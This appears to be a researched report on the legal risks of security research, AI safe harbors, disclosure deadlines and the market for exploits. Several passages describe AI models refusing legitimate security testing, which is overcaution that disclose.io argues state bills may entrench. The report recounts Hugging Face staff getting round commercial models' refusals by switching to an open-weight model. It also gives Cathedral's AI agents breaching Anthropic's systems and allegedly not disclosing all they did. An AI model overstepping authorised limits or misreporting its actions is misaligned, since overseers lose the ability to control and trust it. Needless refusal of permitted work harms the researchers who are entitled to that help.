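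In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against people doing good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must test in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws in a system to extort its owner does not count. The policy's main weakness is that defendants cannot enforce it in court, as disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection for researchers, notes in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress.

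Even a small legal risk can outweigh a typical reward. If a researcher has a 1% chance of facing a lawsuit that costs $100,000 to defend, the expected cost is $1,000, more than the $800 median bounty on HackerOne. American defendants usually pay their own lawyers even when they win.

Copyright law creates a separate risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which include software. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a car's software to look for flaws could violate the ban even without distributing a copy. The Library of Congress grants three-year exemptions, including one for good-faith security research, but that exemption doesn't protect researchers under other laws, including the CFAA.

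In October 2024 the Library refused a further exemption for researchers who test generative AI models for bias and other harmful behavior. The Copyright Office reasoned that these researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, so lifting the ban on bypassing locks would not help. The decision left unclear whether a jailbreak could ever count as bypassing a lock. In the next review, now under way, petitions to renew the security exemption were due by August 24, 2026, and comments on them by September 28. The present exemption runs until October 2027.

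A researcher who breaks no law can still lose access to an AI model. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid jailbreaks. The film artist Reid Southen lost more than one account with the image generator Midjourney after testing whether it would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Neither the Justice Department's policy nor the copyright exemption requires a company to keep someone as a customer.

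Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime almost regardless of motive, so good faith gives little protection to someone whose test produces it. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gives finders guidance on such cases.

### Safe harbors for AI research

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Longpre and other researchers, several of whom later worked on FLARE-AI, asked AI companies for two such promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not take legal action against people who test its models in the public interest and follow established practice for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbor, it would not close their accounts for this work.

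Protection for good-faith research depends heavily on who judges good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic made that decision themselves, so either could in principle have withdrawn protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge. It suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers who need accounts, and that companies could hear appeals against suspensions.

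Companies reasonably worry that the technical safe harbor's promise never to close researchers' accounts would give criminals a reason to pose as researchers. A request for help with a nerve agent looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or a poisoner. Independent vetting reduces that problem, but it favors people backed by a university or employer.

Safe harbor clauses have since become common among vendors whose policies mention AI flaws. By August 2025, Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of those policies and 18% of the others. That works out to roughly 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five. The count includes any form of safe harbor, so it does not show how many vendors met the 2024 proposal's condition on good faith. Many policies also require researchers to obey "all applicable laws" without naming any, which is little help when the legality of a test depends on whether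 the vendor has authorized it.

In January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording for an AI safe harbor, which benefits researchers only if HackerOne's customers adopt it. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would forbid it.

### Ten state bills without a safe harbor

Legislators could protect researchers whether or not companies choose to. disclose.io examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states, as they stood in August 2026. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills mostly require large AI developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of the bills makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbor.

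disclose.io's concern is an indirect effect on researchers who use AI models to test other software. Most of the bills list cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for. A developer will therefore want to show that it limits its models' hacking abilities, but it often can't tell a hired tester from a criminal by looking at their requests. The safest course for the developer is to refuse both.

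The bills require much less than that. California's law and those modeled on it cover disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an ordinary security test would cause. AI companies were already refusing hacking requests before anyone drafted these bills. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, commercial models' safeguards blocked its staff's requests, and the staff switched to an open-weight model. disclose.io presents its claim about the new laws' effect as an inference, and the Hugging Face case supports only its claim about existing filters. The laws may still give companies a reason not to loosen those filters.

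Connecticut's law comes closest to what disclose.io wants. It defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, or access beyond the authorization given, that damages data or a system or makes them unavailable, so a test approved by the system's owner is not a cyberattack. But the law does not stop an AI developer from treating the test as misuse and blocking it. disclose.io proposes adding a sentence to each bill clarifying that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test. The sentence would not force a company to help, but its lawyers could cite it when someone asked why the model answers such requests.

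The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. It has no provision for security research.

### The limits of permission: Cathedral and Anthropic

A company can invite people to attack its systems and still disagree with them about what it allowed. Cathedral, a months-old cybersecurity startup founded by former members of the Trump administration's cost-cutting body DOGE, tested Anthropic under the company's bug bounty. According to Cathedral, its AI agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. *The Washington Post* first reported this account in October 2026, and *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes it.

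Cathedral reported its findings in early October and also alerted the software's makers, according to Inc. Russia. Cathedral maintains that it followed industry practice by accessing as little data as possible. It called the result a warning to every American company that weaknesses in ordinary office software can expose even the most advanced organizations.

Anthropic confirms the intrusion but says it reached only some sales, personnel and IT systems. These held contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records. Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses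 Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

Both companies stand to gain from their own version of events. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services, including to at least three federal agencies, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, as TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* points out. Alex Stamos, now security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed outside software better.

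Both accounts could be true. Cathedral could have read as little data as possible and still not told Anthropic about everything its agents did. None of the three outlets says what Cathedral allegedly left out, so outsiders cannot judge the accusation. The outlets also do not report whether Anthropic will pay a bounty.

Anthropic can give permission only for what it controls. If another company runs the flawed software, Anthropic can allow a researcher to look for Anthropic's data on that company's servers, but it cannot promise that the company won't sue. Permission also usually depends on following the program's rules. A researcher who breaks one may lose the safe harbor and face an argument that the access was unauthorized all along. AI agents add to this risk because they can try many routes in a few hours and may cross a boundary before a supervisor notices. A researcher who uses agents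 needs a complete record of their actions to show that they followed the rules, or to report honestly that they did not.

### What secrecy agreements protect

Many programs also offer payment or legal protection only to researchers who keep their findings secret. This secrecy mostly benefits users until the vendor has fixed the flaw. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks are posted on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Secrecy also makes vendors more willing to share information that helps researchers test properly.

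A secrecy agreement with no end date can remove a vendor's incentive to fix a flaw. Suppose a fix would cost the vendor $100,000, and publication of the unfixed flaw would cost it $150,000 in lost business. The vendor fixes the flaw. But suppose it can instead pay the finder $20,000 for permanent silence. If there is a 10% chance that an attack will later cost the vendor $200,000, its expected cost without a fix is only $40,000, so leaving the flaw in place is cheaper. A secrecy clause that expires after an agreed time would restore the threat of publication while still protecting users during the repair.

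A company can also use a bounty to conceal a data theft. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign secrecy agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The public learned of the theft a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony.

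Finders can turn down such terms, but they may have to give up the money. Nine of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' comparison allow public disclosure. Only about half of the AI vendor policies that Piao and colleagues studied include guidelines on publication, so under the rest, finders may not know what they are agreeing to until they ask.

In 2019 the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found that a website could pull Mac users into a Zoom video call with their cameras on. Leitschuh refused Zoom's bounty because its terms would have barred publishing the flaw even after a fix, and published it about three months after first reporting it. Zoom initially defended the small hidden program that made the flaw possible, but released an update removing it the day after Leitschuh published.

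## How disclosure deadlines push vendors to fix flaws

Leitschuh's publication put pressure on Zoom because customers knew about the flaw and could blame the company. A disclosure deadline applies this pressure in advance, because the finder tells the vendor at the start when the details will become public, whether or not a patch is ready.

### Why vendors patch late

Fixing a flaw quickly is expensive. The vendor has to take engineers off other work and may have to release an update outside its usual schedule. Waiting is cheaper for the vendor, while most of the harm from waiting falls on users. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built a model of this conflict. A public body such as CERT/CC chooses the day T on which it will publish a flaw. The vendor then chooses the day t on which it will release a patch, so as to minimize:

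Vendor's cost = C(t) + λ × D(t, T)

C(t) is the cost of having a patch ready by day t, which falls if the vendor takes longer. D(t, T) is the users' total loss from attacks, which grows each day without a patch, and faster after publication. λ is the share of that loss that the vendor bears, for instance because customers leave. The cost to society, C(t) + D(t, T), includes all of the users' loss.

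The vendor delays a patch until the saving from waiting one more day falls to λ times the extra harm to users, where λ is the weight the vendor gives to that harm. If λ is less than 1, the patch comes later than would be best for society. A threat to publish the flaw on day T makes further delay more expensive for the vendor, so it releases the patch sooner, often just as the deadline arrives.

In an invented example, a patch costs $9 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes. Until the patch comes out, users lose $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $160,000 a day if it is public. The vendor bears 4% of these losses.

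| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch | Users' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 150 | $60,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,560,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $150,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 37.5 | $240,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,740,000 |

Society's total cost would be lowest, at $600,000, if the vendor released a patch on day 30. A 30-day deadline does not achieve this, because the vendor finds it cheaper to miss the deadline by about a week than to speed up further. Users lose $1.2 million in that week, which makes the total cost higher than with no deadline. A deadline helps only if it is short enough to put pressure on the vendor and long enough that the vendor will meet it.

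In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora and Telang worked with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang to measure how vendors respond when a flaw is published, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would have about a 2.5% chance after publication, which would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than companies selling closed software.

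This effect is large, but it applies to flaws that were already public. Finders who set a deadline hope the threat of disclosure will make the vendor fix the flaw, so that they rarely have to disclose an unfixed one.

### Project Zero's record

The main practical test of disclosure deadlines is Google's Project Zero, which had applied its 90-day deadline to more than 2,000 flaws by July 2025. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to shipping a patch within those 14 days, partly because a vendor's regular monthly update had been due two days after a deadline.

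Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between the introduction of the grace period and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 (12.4%) during the two-week grace period. The remaining 60, about 3%, became public without a patch. So vendors fixed four out of five of the flaws that missed the 90-day deadline before the grace period ended, which suggests that many were working toward the deadline, as the model predicts.

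It is harder to tell how much the deadline sped up patching. As evidence, Project Zero cites the slow fixes it saw before it set deadlines, one vendor whose response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another that doubled how often it released security updates. But the team has no comparison group of similar flaws that it reported without a deadline, and vendors may have been improving for other reasons.

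Some early figures also made the policy look more effective than it was. Google (2015) reported that vendors had met the deadline for 95% of the 73 flaws "filed and fixed" after October 1, 2014. Only about four and a half months had passed since that date, so the count left out any flaw that took longer to fix.

Project Zero has enforced its deadlines strictly. If a vendor says it will not fix a flaw, the team publishes the details, so a vendor cannot avoid disclosure by dismissing the report. By July 2025 Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

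When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero gives the vendor seven days to fix it, with a possible three-day grace period. It reasons that secrecy protects users much less once they are being harmed.

### Time for users to install the patch

Until 2020, Project Zero generally published the details of a flaw soon after its patch came out. That year it tried waiting the full 90 days even if a patch came out sooner. The team hoped that vendors would patch earlier, since a vendor that finished on day 20 would give its users 70 days to install the update before attackers could read about the flaw. Willis (2021), of Project Zero, reported that the timing of patches did not change significantly.

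In 2021 Google Project Zero switched to a rule it called "90+30." Vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and if they did, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch. A flaw patched on day 47, for example, would be published on day 77. Willis expected to shorten the rule to 84+28 in 2022 and to keep reducing it, but the team kept 90+30 until November 2026.

A released patch may still take a long time to reach users. A company that makes phone chips, for example, sends its fix to phone makers, which have to build it into their own updates. Project Zero calls this delay the "upstream patch gap." Willis (2025) announced that, to shorten it, the team would publish a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Phone makers can then ask the chip company about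 a fix they might otherwise not have heard about.

Willis argues that the notices in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* do not help attackers because any complex product has flaws. But the notices identify products that a skilled team has recently found a flaw in, which could help an attacker decide where to search. One entry names Apple's "Image Frameworks," which is more specific than macOS but still leaves a great deal of code to search.

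### The move to 30 days

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped its 90+30 policy. In every ordinary case, it now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, with no grace period. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The table shows when a flaw's details become public under each rule.

| Patch released | 90+30 | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
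|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

For now, the change gives more secrecy to vendors that patch early. It essentially repeats the 2020 rule, which did not make vendors patch earlier. If they patch faster this time, the shorter limits to come will probably be the reason.

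Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's three reasons for the policy, all of which involve AI. AI models help attackers find flaws, so someone else is more likely to discover a flaw while the vendor is fixing it. They also help attackers turn a patch into an exploit, so withholding details for 30 days after a patch protects few people. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

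The first reason can change the result in the worked example. If attackers find so many secret flaws that users lose $80,000 a day before publication, the total cost with no deadline rises to about $4.4 million. With a 30-day deadline, the total is about $3.8 million, even though the vendor still misses the date by a week. Publication adds less to users' losses in this case because secrecy was protecting them less.

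Cheaper patching would also help. With the original losses, if AI tools cut the cost of making a patch by 75%, the vendor would meet the 30-day deadline and the total would be $375,000. But the vendor must also test and release the patch, and AI may speed up those steps less than it speeds up writing the patch.

Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days after Project Zero did, for flaws that its Claude models find in other organizations' software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, vendors will have 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. After a patch, Anthropic will wait another 30 days before publishing full details, which gives users time to install the update. Its deadline for serious flaws will reach 30 days a year before Project Zero's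 does.

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, whereas in the Arora model, the more users lose each day, the sooner a patch should come. Project Zero's reason is that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is a weak argument on its own, because the expected harm depends on both the chance of discovery and the damage that follows. Its better argument is that deadlines based on severity would add to its workload by giving vendors a reason to dispute every rating. It also says it reports only flaws of substantial severity, so it has less need to distinguish between them.

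### Objections to shorter deadlines

A vendor in a hurry may release a bad patch. 9to5Google's *Google’s Project Zero trialing full 90 days before disclosing vulnerabilities* (2020) reported that Project Zero had often seen vendors block one way of exploiting a flaw without fixing the underlying mistake, so attackers could get their exploit working again with a small change. Project Zero worried that its own emphasis on speed could make this worse. But when Arora, Telang and Xu let the vendor choose the quality of its patch as well as the date, a longer period of secrecy did not always lead to a better patch.

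Short deadlines are especially hard for small projects. In April 2026 the developer Lucas Holt (2026) objected on a security mailing list to publishing flaws in such projects without warning. Holt did not expect 90 days' notice but thought "a few would be nice," because even a fix written with AI needs testing before release. Holt also said that people are more likely to scan large, popular projects, so a flaw in a small one may stay undiscovered for longer. This weakens the case for giving every project the same deadline.

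Vendors that Project Zero consulted also objected that strict deadlines can lead them to fix the flaws it reports before more severe ones from finders who set no deadline. Project Zero has acknowledged that some vendors already do this, and argues that more finders should set deadlines. Vendors would then have less reason to put Project Zero's reports first, but maintainers who already face a backlog of flaws found with AI would come under more pressure. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up." In the model's terms, a vendor that gives up no longer responds to the threat of publication, so publication only harms its users.

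Shorter deadlines also leave less time for installing patches. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys says that monthly patching is now slower than disclosure. Some updates are much harder to install than a browser's. According to Hackaday, a company fixing the Java flaw that Calif disclosed early has to replace Java everywhere it runs, including in every packaged copy of an application that contains it. Companies that can't do this quickly can switch off the faulty code with a startup option for now.

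AI has also made it faster to work out an exploit from a patch. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used an AI model to build a working exploit in half an hour from the changes in a security update for React, a popular tool for building websites. This used to take experienced people days. It is one case, and Anand is an expert, but broader figures suggest that attackers are making more use of known flaws. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found attackers exploited 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Zero-days accounted for only three of the additional 7.5.

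Project Zero concludes from this evidence that there is little point in hiding details once a patch is public. A critic could use the same evidence to argue that faster patches will not help much if users take weeks to install them, because attackers usually exploit the flaw before users have updated. The figures suggest that saving a day in installing updates may now help more than saving a day in writing them.

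### Would nginx2root have met the deadline?

A set of flaws in the web server nginx shows how a vendor might cope with 30 days. Much of the internet depends on nginx, which the company F5 maintains. In the fall of 2026 the security company Xint found five flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and named them nginx2root. Leano (2026), in *Disclosing an Internet Breaker*, gives Xint's timeline:

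| Date | Event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| October 16 | Xint reports the flaws through HackerOne | 0 |
| October 20 | HackerOne finishes checking them | 4 |
| October 27 | The reports reach the nginx developers | 11 |
| November 10 | Xint tests the patches and confirms that they work | 25 |
| November 19 | Scheduled release of the patches | 34 |

F5 would have met a 60-day deadline easily but missed a 30-day one by four days. Its developers first saw the reports 11 days after F5 received them, and had patches ready for testing two weeks later. F5 released the patches nine days after the successful test. It could therefore have met a 30-day deadline without writing the patches any faster, by getting the reports to its developers within a week. Some of the last nine days may have been useful for preparing the release.

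This was an urgent case at a company with paid developers, and it still took more than 30 days. A volunteer project with several such reports at once would probably take longer.

The case also supports Project Zero's concern that other people may find the same flaws. F5 credited other researchers with independently finding two of the five flaws. Several of them reported the most important one after Xint did, and someone may have reported the second before Xint. An attacker who found the same flaws would not have told F5. F5 credited nobody else with finding the remaining three, so keeping those secret may have protected users.

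A deadline also doesn't limit how long the finder waits before reporting a flaw. Leano's timeline dates the discovery of all five flaws to October 11, but according to the text, two Xint researchers had found the first one in mid-September. If the text is right, about a month passed before F5 heard of that flaw, nearly as long as F5 then took to release a patch.

### Repair times for US agencies

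Finders can pressure vendors, but they can't make users install a patch. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to do so through binding operational directives (BODs). BOD 22-01, issued in November 2021, created a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By default, it gave agencies two weeks to fix each listed flaw, or six months if the flaw's CVE number dated from before 2021. A more recent directive, BOD 26-04, also sets mandatory repair times.

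These directives bind only the agencies, not the vendors. If there is no patch, an agency may have to use a workaround or stop using the product, which gives the vendor a commercial reason to release one quickly. Under BOD 22-01, the deadline period begins only after an attack is discovered and CISA lists the flaw. Two weeks is a demanding schedule for a large agency, but it leaves plenty of time for an attack if an attacker can work out an exploit in half an hour.

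## The market for exploits that stay secret

Disclosure deadlines have no effect when a finder sells a flaw instead of reporting it. The buyer wants the vendor to stay unaware of the flaw for as long as possible, and the price depends on how long the flaw is likely to stay secret.

### What buyers pay for

Ellis distinguishes four things that people loosely call a bug: the flaw itself, an exploit that uses the flaw to gain some control over a machine, a chain of exploits that reaches the attacker's goal, and lasting access to the target's data. Governments pay the highest prices for the last two. They require the exploit to be reliable, because a failed attempt can crash a phone and make its owner suspicious, and exclusive, because each additional user raises the risk of discovery. They also require someone to keep it working when the vendor changes the software.

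An iPhone exploit kit called Coruna gives an idea of how much work that takes. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), the kit contains 23 exploits that form five complete chains, covering versions of the iPhone's operating system from September 2019 to December 2023. Five of the exploits attack the browser engine, where each chain starts. The first works up to version 15.1.1, and the others take over at 15.2, 15.6, 16.2 and 16.6. Covering about four years of versions therefore took five exploits for the first stage alone. The rest of the kit escapes the browser's sandbox and gets past the phone's other defenses.

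### A sale, step by step

The most detailed public record of such sales comes from the prosecution of Peter Williams, an Australian who became general manager of Trenchant, a division of the US defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits only for the US government and selected allies. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole at least eight exploit components from its secure network and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), an article in journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, uses a court document to describe the terms of the sales.

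In April 2022 Williams contacted the broker under the name John Taylor and signed a contract for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. The broker generally agreed to make a first payment once it had confirmed in testing that the code worked, then to pay more if it kept working. In one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. A seller can sometimes find a way around a patch, but if the exploit stays broken, the payments stop. Under a $500,000 contract from June 2025, Williams was due $300,000 first, then two payments of $100,000, so an early patch could have cost him 40% of the price.

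Under these terms, Williams faced the seller's side of Arrow's information paradox because he had to hand over the code before the broker paid. The broker's main reason to pay was probably to get the next tool. Buyers often carry more of the risk than Operation Zero did. d'Antoine (2026) writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that customers generally cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it.

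### Advertised prices and real payments

Brokers publish price lists to attract sellers, but they seldom publish what they pay. The table puts some advertised prices next to payments that later became public. Crowdfense and Zerodium are exploit brokers, and Hacking Team was an Italian spyware company whose internal records leaked. The Crowdfense prices come from Pesoli and colleagues, and the Zerodium and Hacking Team payments come from Ellis.

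| Buyer | What it wanted or bought | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero, 2023 | Phone exploits | $200,000 to $20 million | Advertised |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | iPhone exploit | $5 million to $7 million | Advertised |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Android exploit | Up to $5 million | Advertised |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Chrome exploit | Up to $3 million | Advertised |
| Zerodium, 2015 | Remote takeover of an iPhone through its browser | $1 million | Paid, according to Zerodium |
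| Hacking Team | Exploit for Adobe's Flash player | $45,000 | Paid |
| Operation Zero, 2022–2025 | Eight components from Williams | $1.3 million in total | Paid |

Crowdfense's acquisition program was worth $30 million, enough for only four iPhone exploits at the top price, so sellers probably can't count on getting the prices it lists.

Ellis exaggerates the gap between Williams's earnings and Operation Zero's advertised prices by dividing his $1.3 million by eight and comparing the result, about $162,000 per exploit, with the broker's $20 million ceiling. Williams sold components, while the highest advertised prices are for complete chains. His contracts also promised more than $4 million, or about $500,000 per component. He collected only about a third of that total, and the FBI confronted him before the last payments were due. A December 2023 contract was for $2 million, which the court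 document described as consistent with the prices the broker had advertised that September, so the advertised rates did influence at least one deal.

### Exclusivity is hard to enforce

Trenchant's customers thought they were getting tools that nobody else had. Williams broke that promise by selling the tools again to Operation Zero, a Russian firm, which then resold some of them. After Williams recognized that a South Korean broker was using code he had written, he still sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

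Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company opened an investigation and had Williams oversee it. It later fired another employee, who told TechCrunch that, according to colleagues, the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denies stealing them. Williams kept selling while the FBI was investigating, and confessed in August 2025 after agents showed him their evidence.

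In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). Zero Day later reported that he must also pay $11.3 million in restitution, almost nine times what he received. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth to Trenchant. If that estimate is roughly right, the tools were worth far more to a company with trusted government customers than to a thief who had to accept a broker's terms.

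Coruna spread even further. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a spyware company was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but thinks there is an active market in "second hand" exploits. The kit could also have been stolen, as the exploits in the Williams case were.

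In January 2024, Apple had patched the newest browser flaw the kit used, more than a year before Google captured the exploit. So an exploit can pass from a buyer who needs secrecy to one who only needs many people to be running old software.

### Who uses zero-days, and against what

Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was available, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

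| Type of product | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Operating systems for computers and phones | 39 |
| Browsers and other products for individuals | 8 |
| Security and networking products for organizations | 21 |
| Other business software and equipment | 22 |

Fifteen of the operating-system flaws were in phones. Microsoft had the most zero-days of any vendor with 25, followed by Google with 11 and Apple with eight, according to SecurityWeek.

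Google could tell who was behind 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted as exploited in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that spyware companies or their customers definitely or probably used 18 of the 42. Chinese state-linked espionage groups used at least 10, and criminals seeking money definitely or probably used nine. This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to spyware companies than to traditional state espionage groups. The spyware companies' customers are mostly governments too, so the distinction is partly about who does the work.

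A spyware company can afford an expensive exploit chain because many customers pay to use it. If a chain costs $6 million and 20 agencies use it, each needs to pay only $300,000 to cover the cost. Ellis cites Atlantic Council research that found government customers for spyware in more than 80 countries, most of which could not build such tools themselves. The drawback is that 20 customers are more likely than one to get caught.

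Criminals pay less. CNews, citing the Russian security firm Bi.Zone, puts the price of zero-days for corporate equipment at $50,000 to $100,000 or more on criminal markets in 2026, while exploits for known flaws in web software cost $500 to $10,000. CNews' *Эксплоит для RD Web Access продают в даркнете за $200 тысяч* (2026) describes a seller asking $200,000 for an exploit for a Windows remote-access service. It also reports that an espionage group had presumably paid $80,000 for an exploit for WinRAR, a file-compression program, and used it against Russian companies.

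Google's count covers only detected attacks, so it leaves out exploits that have stayed secret. Every flaw in the 2025 figures now has a patch. The true number for security appliances is probably higher, because they often cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an attack. Google also counts each flaw in a chain of exploits separately, so one attack on a phone may add three or more to the total.

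Adverts on criminal forums offer another partial view. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports on zero-day exploits that Bi.Zone found for sale between January and October 2026. The firm was able to check 70% of the offers against published flaws, and it found no match for 77% of those. Many of these flaws may still be secret, but others may never have existed, since a fraudster can advertise an exploit without having one.

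The rise in zero-day attacks mentioned earlier was from a monthly average of eight in 2025 to 11 in January to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Much of the increase came from August, which had 22 attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The other seven months averaged about nine.

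The security company VulnCheck uses a broader definition and gets larger numbers. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited about 23% of them (roughly 116) by the day the flaw's CVE record came out, down from 29% in 2025. A vendor may release a patch before the CVE record appears, so not all of the 116 were zero-days in Google's sense.

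### Why better security raises prices

Ellis illustrates the rise in difficulty with a 2019 talk by Mark Dowd, who founded one of the companies that became Trenchant. Taking and keeping full control of an iPhone required about five components in 2015 and about ten by 2019, because Apple had added several new barriers that each needed their own bypass.

More components cost more to find and make the chain more fragile. If each component has an independent 97% chance of surviving a month without a patch, a five-part chain has an 86% chance and lasts about seven months on average. A ten-part chain has a 74% chance and lasts less than four months. The seller can replace a broken part but has to be paid for that work, so upkeep becomes a larger share of the price. Ellis estimates that for the best-protected products, upkeep exceeds the original cost of finding and building the chain within 12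 to 18 months.

Prices can also fall. Zerodium once cut its offer from $1.5 million to $1 million for a kind of iPhone exploit that required the target to tap a link, because it had too many of them.

High prices redirect attacks more than they stop them. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days Google counted in 2025, a sharp drop from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser security is working, though they think attackers have also become better at hiding. Attacks on business products reached a record 48% of the total. Many of those products have simple flaws, such as running a command that an attacker has typed into a web form, and one such flaw may be enough to get in. A buyer who wants a company's files may be able to get them through an attack on its firewall that costs far less than a $5 million phone exploit.

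### Could vendors buy the exploits themselves?

Vendors or governments could try to buy the same exploits as brokers and fix the flaws instead of keeping them secret. In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing bid and publish everything it bought. In Kannan and Telang's model, described earlier, users did best under a similar arrangement, in which a public body paid for flaws and told everyone about them.

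At $5 million each, buying all 90 zero-days that Google counted in 2025 would have cost $450 million. That is about 26 times what Google paid in bounties that year, but it seems small for a large government or a group of the biggest technology companies.

A vendor also needs less than a spy agency does. It can break a ten-part chain by buying one part, at least until the seller finds a replacement. It doesn't need exclusivity, because a patch makes every copy of the exploit less useful, including any the seller has secretly sold to others. It may even persuade someone who has already sold an exploit to report the flaw. Under terms like those of Williams's last contract, a seller who has received the first $300,000 has only $200,000 still to come. A bounty above $200,000 would make it profitable to tell the vendor and give up the rest, if the seller didn't mind losing the broker as a customer.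 Brokers could respond by paying less upfront.

But the bill would soon exceed $450 million. An agency that values an exploit at $10 million and now buys it for $5 million can raise its offer, and the vendor would then have to raise its own. Soghoian thought vendors could never win this bidding war against the NSA. Higher prices would still do some good by pricing out police forces and smaller governments.

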